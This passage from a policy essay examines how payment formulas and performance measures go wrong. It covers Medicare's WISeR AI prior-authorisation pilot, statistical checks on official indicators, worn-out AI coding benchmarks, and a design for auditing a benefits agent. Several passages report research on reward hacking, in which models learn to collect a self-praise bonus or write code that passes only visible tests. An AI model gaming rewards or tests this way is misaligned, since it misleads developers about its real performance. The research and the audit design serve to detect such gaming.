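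The right to appeal offers limited protection because a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment, submitting a claim and having Medicare reject it. If the patient never gets the treatment, there is no rejected claim to appeal, and the patient depends on the doctor to ask again.

Refusals also cost the company more to review than approvals, because a clinician must review every refusal but not every approval, and the company pays to review any repeat requests. If these reviews cost an extra $200 per refusal on average, wrongful refusals are still profitable, leaving aside penalties, when more than about 8 per cent of them are not overturned.

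The quality score changes the calculation for a company as a whole. Suppose the company correctly refuses 1,000 requests, which would earn it $2,425,000, and wrongly refuses 100 people who never get the decision reversed.

| Quality band | Income with 100 wrongful refusals | Change from refusing only correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Top (100%) | $2,667,500 | +$242,500 |
| Middle (95%) | $2,534,125 | +$109,125 |
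| Bottom (90%) | $2,400,750 | −$24,250 |

The penalty removes the profit only if audits put the company in the bottom band. Once there, it earns $2,182.50 for each further refusal, and a worse score cannot reduce its pay any further. CMS has stronger deterrents outside the formula. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists corrective action plans, withheld payments and expulsion from the programme as possible responses to poor performance.

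The formula also pays for refusals that have little to do with medicine. A company can refuse a request over technical errors or too little evidence, and the guide's payment conditions are the same for these refusals as for refusals of useless operations. The doctor can fix the error and ask again, but if she doesn't, the company gets its share. The same rule would reward a benefits agent for rejecting applicants over missing documents.

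Suppose a company has a model that accurately estimates the chance that a request meets Medicare's rules. The company could automatically approve every request above 70 per cent, or only those above 95 per cent, and send the rest to clinicians. The stricter cut-off takes more of the clinicians' time but gives them more chances to refuse requests. The payment formula can influence which cut-off the company chooses, even if the model is unbiased and its training had nothing to do with money.

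### The case for WISeR and the case against it

CMS first points out that doctors also have a financial incentive. Traditional Medicare pays them for each treatment, so they can earn more by providing care that patients don't need. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection.

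Some evidence suggests that prior authorisation saves money. After Medicare introduced it for a few outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and vein procedures, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. CMS says the policy contributed to the fall. An evaluation of a similar programme for routine ambulance journeys found no harm to patients' access to care or its quality. These results support reviewing requests in advance, but they do not show that it is safe to pay the reviewer a share of the savings.

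CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* responds to the complaint that the companies have a reason to refuse requests by citing human review, audits, unlimited repeat requests, and the companies' loss of payment after a successful appeal. It also says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible. The list of treatments excludes emergency care, and from 2026 doctors who win approval for at least 90 per cent of their requests can become exempt.

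That exemption creates another conflict of interest, because the company's own decisions help determine which doctors qualify. Once a doctor is exempt, the company can no longer refuse that doctor's requests.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, objects that the formula rewards refusals and that the quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. It also doubts that human review is enough, since research has shown that AI recommendations often influence the people checking them. EFF says that little is known about the AI systems the companies use.

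*Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) argues that WISeR delays critical care for the patients who need it most. Yaver finds it ironic that CMS announced the programme within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorisation. CMS replies that the promise concerned requirements that were no longer needed, whereas WISeR targets a short list of treatments open to abuse.

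The critics' objection to the formula is persuasive, because Medicare had an alternative. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. A contractor paid this way has less reason to look hard for waste, but it does not earn more by turning down a patient who qualifies. WISeR strongly rewards one goal and relies on a small adjustment and a threat of expulsion to protect the others.

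### The first months of WISeR

Companies are supposed to decide most requests within three days. Internal reports obtained by EFF show that the companies missed this limit for a significant number of requests in the first few months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. In February 2026, CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases still had no decision letter, some after 23 days.

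Hanson reports that CMS sent warnings or demands to four of the six companies between January and March. The Arizona company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for opening its website for requests, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start.

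In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, respondents said that patients used to have the procedures within about two weeks, but that approval alone now took four to eight weeks. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they have a financial reason to object, but CMS's own letters support the complaint about delays. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial to KFF Health News as "horrendous". Some doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients had cried in pain while waiting.

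The refusal figures are harder to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". But CMS chose these treatments because it thought many were wasteful, so a high refusal rate could be justified. Judging the rate would require knowing how many refusals broke Medicare's rules, and EFF's account of the records doesn't include that number.

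Much of the early trouble seems to have come from a rushed start, which would have caused delays under almost any payment rule. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the system worked. The formula would have paid it nothing for those approvals, so the early problems don't show that the companies were simply trying to refuse requests.

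Hanson notes that the letters do not show whether patients lost care they needed or how individual patients fared. CMS has promised an independent evaluation of the programme's effect on costs and quality. Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reports that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages of records in October.

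In June 2026 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes the vote as following party lines.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR effectively transferred some decisions about Medicare payments to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect. WISeR has continued under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try again to cut off its funding in the next spending bill.

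## Which checks keep a measure usable once it is in force?

WISeR started about a month after one of its six companies told Medicare that the company's software was unfinished. Government statisticians have rules meant to prevent such premature starts, and rules for handling a measure that goes wrong once it is in use. AI developers have begun to adopt similar checks for their tests, but they have much less time to apply them.

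### Before a measure is adopted

Atkinson's principle D, which the UK Statistics Authority reaffirmed in 2025, sets five conditions for counting the output of a new service directly:

1. The indicator adequately covers the full range of what the service does.
2. It allows for changes in quality.
3. Statisticians have tested its effects, service by service.
4. They have considered how the figure will look when published, especially the productivity estimate it implies.
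5. There is provision for regular review.

The fourth condition reflects the implausible productivity figures that led to Atkinson's review.

The ONS also publishes new measures on a trial basis. Its counts for benefits and tax administration began as "statistics under development". A quarterly productivity series that started in February 2025 still had a similar label a year later, in *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026). A trial gives users time to find faults while little depends on the figures. Because the stakes are low, it doesn't show how people will behave once their pay depends on the figures.

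Bojke and colleagues, health economists at York, drew up seven criteria for testing possible quality measures, based on three published lists and a workshop with experts. Six reviewers, including one from the health department and one from the ONS, then used the criteria to judge 77 indicators that the NHS already collected. Not every reviewer answered every question. For each criterion, the table shows an indicator that did badly.

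| Criterion | What it requires | Weak example | Reviewers who passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A clear statement of what is measured and how to read it | Quality of life of carers | 3 of 6 |
| Added value | Information that no other indicator gives | One-year survival from all cancers | 0 of 5 |
| Benefit | Something that people value | Share of dementia cases diagnosed | 1 of 6 |
| Attribution | Something the health service controls | Employment of people with mental illness | 0 of 5 |
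| Consistency | The same measure from year to year | Patients' experience of emergency departments | 0 of 6 |
| Measurability | Prompt figures, at least once a year | Quality of life with a long-term condition | 2 of 6 |
| Validity | A real difference between good and bad care, with little chance or bias | Number of safety incidents reported | 2 of 6 |

Only one indicator, emergency readmissions within 30 days, passed every criterion with at least 80 per cent of the reviewers who answered. Three passed with a threshold of 70 per cent, eight with 60 per cent and 17 with 50 per cent. Some of those 17 would have added little to a short list. The figure for carers' quality of life, for example, hardly changed from year to year.

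The criteria are good for choosing a statistic but incomplete for choosing a reward. The published lists included whether hospitals could manipulate an indicator, but none of York's seven criteria mentions this directly. Readmissions, the indicator that did best, is the same kind of measure that the United States has used to fine hospitals, and the effect of those fines on deaths is disputed.

### Looking for other evidence

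Under Principle H, statisticians should seek independent evidence about productivity, a practice they call triangulation, because no single number can describe a complex service. Under Principle I, they should also state their margins of error.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2011), an outside check, found that the ONS did the first with some difficulty and the second hardly at all. It praised the ONS for comparing its education figures with 13 other indicators and its healthcare figures with 17 findings and outside factors. But readers could not easily tell what this evidence meant as a whole. A fall in smoking, for example, might raise or lower healthcare output. The ONS admitted that it did not always have the expertise to draw conclusions.

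The assessors suggested asking several experts to estimate the change in productivity without relying on the ONS's calculations. This method is better because experts who have already seen the official figure can usually find a reason to believe it.

There is stronger evidence from schools that a second measure can expose a false improvement. Koretz's comparison of old and new tests exposed one. England runs its National Reference Test every year on the same principle.

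The assessors found that the ONS's articles gave the size of past revisions but no other measure of the quality of its estimates. Revisions can be large. The 2025 revision for benefits administration changed an estimated fall in productivity to a rise.

The assessment also separated the measurer from the measured, but only partly, because the UK Statistics Authority both oversees the ONS and scrutinises its statistics. Even so, its assessors set 16 requirements, one of which was for a revisions policy because they could not find an existing one. A separate organisation, Straight Statistics, had already spotted that the ONS had, in an article, mistaken a change of method for a jump in alcohol consumption. The ONS quickly corrected the article.

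### Revising and withdrawing a measure

When statisticians change their methods, they can recalculate earlier years with the new ones, as the ONS did in 2025, so that the change of method does not look like a change in the service. If the old data do not allow this, Bojke and colleagues recommend measuring the changeover year with both the old and new methods.

Suppose an index rises from 100 to 104 under the old definition. The new definition gives a score of 80 for that year and 84 for the next, a rise of 5 per cent. The statistician applies the 5 per cent to 104 and gets 109.2. Without a year scored under both definitions, the index would seem to fall from 104 to 84.

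Sometimes it is better to stop reporting a measure. By 2016, education was one of only two services whose output the ONS adjusted for quality, which made the measure look more advanced than it was. It had several known faults, and people discussing education policy did not use it. According to the UK Statistics Authority, these problems led to the suspension of the separate education productivity bulletin.

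Later, the pandemic disrupted the model that spread GCSE results over pupils' years at school, and the ONS had to suspend parts of the method from 2019. It kept measuring education as part of its figures for all public services, and introduced revised methods in 2024 and 2025.

Withdrawing the bulletin was sensible, since producing a figure takes skilled people even if nobody uses it. But the ONS had known about the faults while it was still publishing, so the suspension does not show that the checks worked well. The ONS also took years to produce a better measure, as it did after withdrawing its Universal Credit statistic.

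The Government Statistical Service's *Changing or ceasing to publish official statistics* advises producers to keep old figures available and help users move to the replacement. Staff shortages can make that difficult. After a critical review in June 2025, the ONS cut back other analysis and moved about 150 skilled roles to support its economic statistics and surveys.

### The same checks on AI benchmarks

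AI benchmarks are the closest equivalent to official indicators, because developers and buyers use them to compare systems. The first check is validity, or whether a high score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is named after.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most would also fail principle I. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

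Newer benchmarks still leave out much of what makes office work hard. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 23 per cent claimed to cover any of six features of work in organisations, such as scattered information or the need for someone else's approval. This is a serious gap for a benefits agent. Calculating an award may be easy once a landlord has sent the tenancy agreement, but few benchmarks would show whether the agent can get that document. Rystrøm and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they examined met all their criteria for public-sector use.

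#### How two coding tests wore out

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model could not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59 per cent of the tasks had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions.

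That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If all were impossible, a model could score no more than about 84 per cent without cheating, and the best score was already 80.9 per cent. The models' training data also included some of the answers, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Scores on the new test had risen from 23 to 80 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 tasks are broken.

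Others had noticed problems with SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by an independent auditor, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable and that the benchmark's developers did not reply to a warning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

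These audits are the best evidence that human checks find faults that don't show up in scores. In the second audit, AI agents investigated the suspect tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks identified 249. The biggest difference was in tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review. This fault matters most for training, because a model can exploit it.

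Both groups looked only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had picked out, so they would have missed any faults among the other 445. Checking a random sample of the 445 would have given an estimate of how many were faulty. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so its decisions about which to keep are not independent, even when its reasons are good.

#### When to retire a test

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to recognise a worn-out benchmark. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the statistical error in that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

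S = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the test can no longer separate the leading models. Suppose the best model scores 92 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90. With the researchers' usual settings, R is 0.22 and the index S is 0.95, so the test can no longer separate them. If the fifth-best scored 75 per cent, S would be 0.11 and the test would still be useful.

Of 60 benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, and older benchmarks were more likely to show it. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

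The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for setting a fixed rule for when to retire them. Its scores depend on how much weight the formula gives to the number of questions. When the researchers changed that weight, the ranking stayed much the same, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in their original band, out of five.

### When training moves faster than the review

An annual review suits a statistic that appears two years late, but it is far too slow for a reward signal. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a fault into a reward to measure how quickly a reward can go wrong.

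Researchers trained a small language model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. One grader scored each answer against a rubric. A second added a bonus if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself. The training algorithm used the total, while the researchers kept the first score separately as a measure unaffected by the bonus.

In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, where a step is one adjustment of the model after a batch of attempts. In five of the six, use of this trick then grew by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. A small model can complete that many steps in hours or days.

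Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's health benchmark score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training with the clean reward raised it to 47.4. A developer who saw only the total reward, including the bonus, would have thought the model was improving.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a similar pattern without using another grader. On two sets of reasoning problems, training accuracy rose sharply while accuracy on separate test problems stagnated or fluctuated. Both papers support checking a held-out measure during training, not just afterwards.

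A held-out measure can still share the reward's faults. On a general test judged by another model, some of Wang's faulty models scored about as well as before, perhaps because the judge rewarded the same tricks. *EvilGenie* (2025) used hidden tests to catch coding agents that had written programs only to pass the visible ones. In three cases, a program with an unreliable shortcut passed both sets of tests because the test cases were poorly chosen. A useful held-out measure therefore needs a different kind of evidence from the reward, such as a person checking the original documents.

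### A specification for a benefits agent

Suppose a council wants an AI agent to help residents claim Universal Credit. The agent explains the rules, collects documents and drafts the application, while the Department for Work and Pensions decides the claim. The numbers below are illustrative.

The council counts one person's problem as one case from first contact until it is settled, however many messages that takes. If the person returns about the same problem within three months, the case reopens. If the person gives up, the case stays in the total as a failure. Each case has a weight, w, equal to the number of entitlements involved, such as housing or childcare. Staff set the weight before the agent sees the case, so the agent can't raise its score by making a case look complicated.

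**Quality.** A result is correct if an entitled person gets the right amount, or a person who isn't entitled gets a clear and accurate explanation. Claiming too much counts as an error, because the person may have to pay it back. The score for each case is

score = w × c × (1 − 0.2d − 0.1u)

Here c is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, d is 1 if the agent caused a delay of more than a week, and u is 1 if the person cannot say what happens next. A correct but delayed claim with three entitlements earns 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points, while a fast but wrong claim earns nothing. This means the council treats five delays as equal to one wrong result, and residents can dispute that weighting.

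Real results take weeks, so the developer trains the agent on past cases for which experts have established the right answer. These should be a random sample of the council's cases, including ones where a landlord holds a vital document or only an official can extend a deadline. The simulated landlords and officials will sometimes behave unrealistically, so a good training score is only a reason to begin a trial.

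During the trial, the council randomly offers 2,000 people the agent and another 2,000 its usual advisers. It counts everyone in the group they started in, and includes any adviser time the agent uses in the agent's costs. Suppose 62 per cent of the agent's group get a correct result within eight weeks, compared with 58 per cent of the other group. The council credits the agent with the difference of 4 percentage points, or 80 extra correct results, rather than all 1,240.

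The margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true difference is probably between 1 and 7 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the council could not tell whether the agent helped. Checking 4,000 results is expensive, but a smaller trial might waste money.

**Constraints.** The software stops the agent from submitting a claim that the person has not approved, closing a case without offering a human adviser, or editing the records used to score it. The council also caps the error rate at 10 per cent for each group of residents, including those who need an interpreter. It checks extra cases from small groups because a general sample would contain too few.

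In a held-out audit, auditors who do not work for the developer check 200 randomly chosen cases each month, including abandoned ones. They start from the original documents and contact the resident, because the agent's summary might hide its mistakes. The developer can study past cases to fix faults, but the audit results are never used in the reward. The developer also tests the agent on separate cases every 50 training steps, with a different grader and some human checking.

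The council suspends the agent if the auditors find 17 or more errors in the month's 200 cases. It expects about 10, an error rate of 5 per cent. If the true rate is still 5 per cent, the count will reach 17 by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate has doubled to 10 per cent, the count has about a 79 per cent chance of reaching 17 in the first month. The council also suspends the agent immediately after any breach of a software block.

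The council suspends the reward separately if training scores rise while results on the separate cases get worse, or if a change in the law makes the stored answers out of date. The developer then returns to the last version that passed. The council has to keep enough advisers to take over, or it will be reluctant to suspend an agent it depends on. Before a new scoring method takes effect, the council scores one month's cases with both the old and new methods.

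| Part | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Audits of American phone and chat services show how counts of calls mislead | The three-month limit and the use of entitlements as weights |
| Quality | Medical and teaching studies show that good-looking answers may not help people | What counts as a correct result, and the penalties of 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Credit | Random assignment removes systematic differences between groups, and the margin of error follows from the sample size | The eight-week limit and the size of the trial |
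| Constraints | Experience with targets shows that services neglect what they do not measure | Which rights are absolute, and the 10 per cent limit |
| Held-out audit | Controlled training shows that a separate score can reveal reward hacking within a few hundred steps | Monthly audits and checks every 50 steps, since the timing comes from one small model |
| Suspension | The rates of false alarms and missed faults follow from the sample size | How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch a fault sooner |

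Individual checks have support, but no published trial has tested this whole combination. Nobody knows how well the checks work together, or whether a council under pressure to save money would suspend an agent when the audit results required it.
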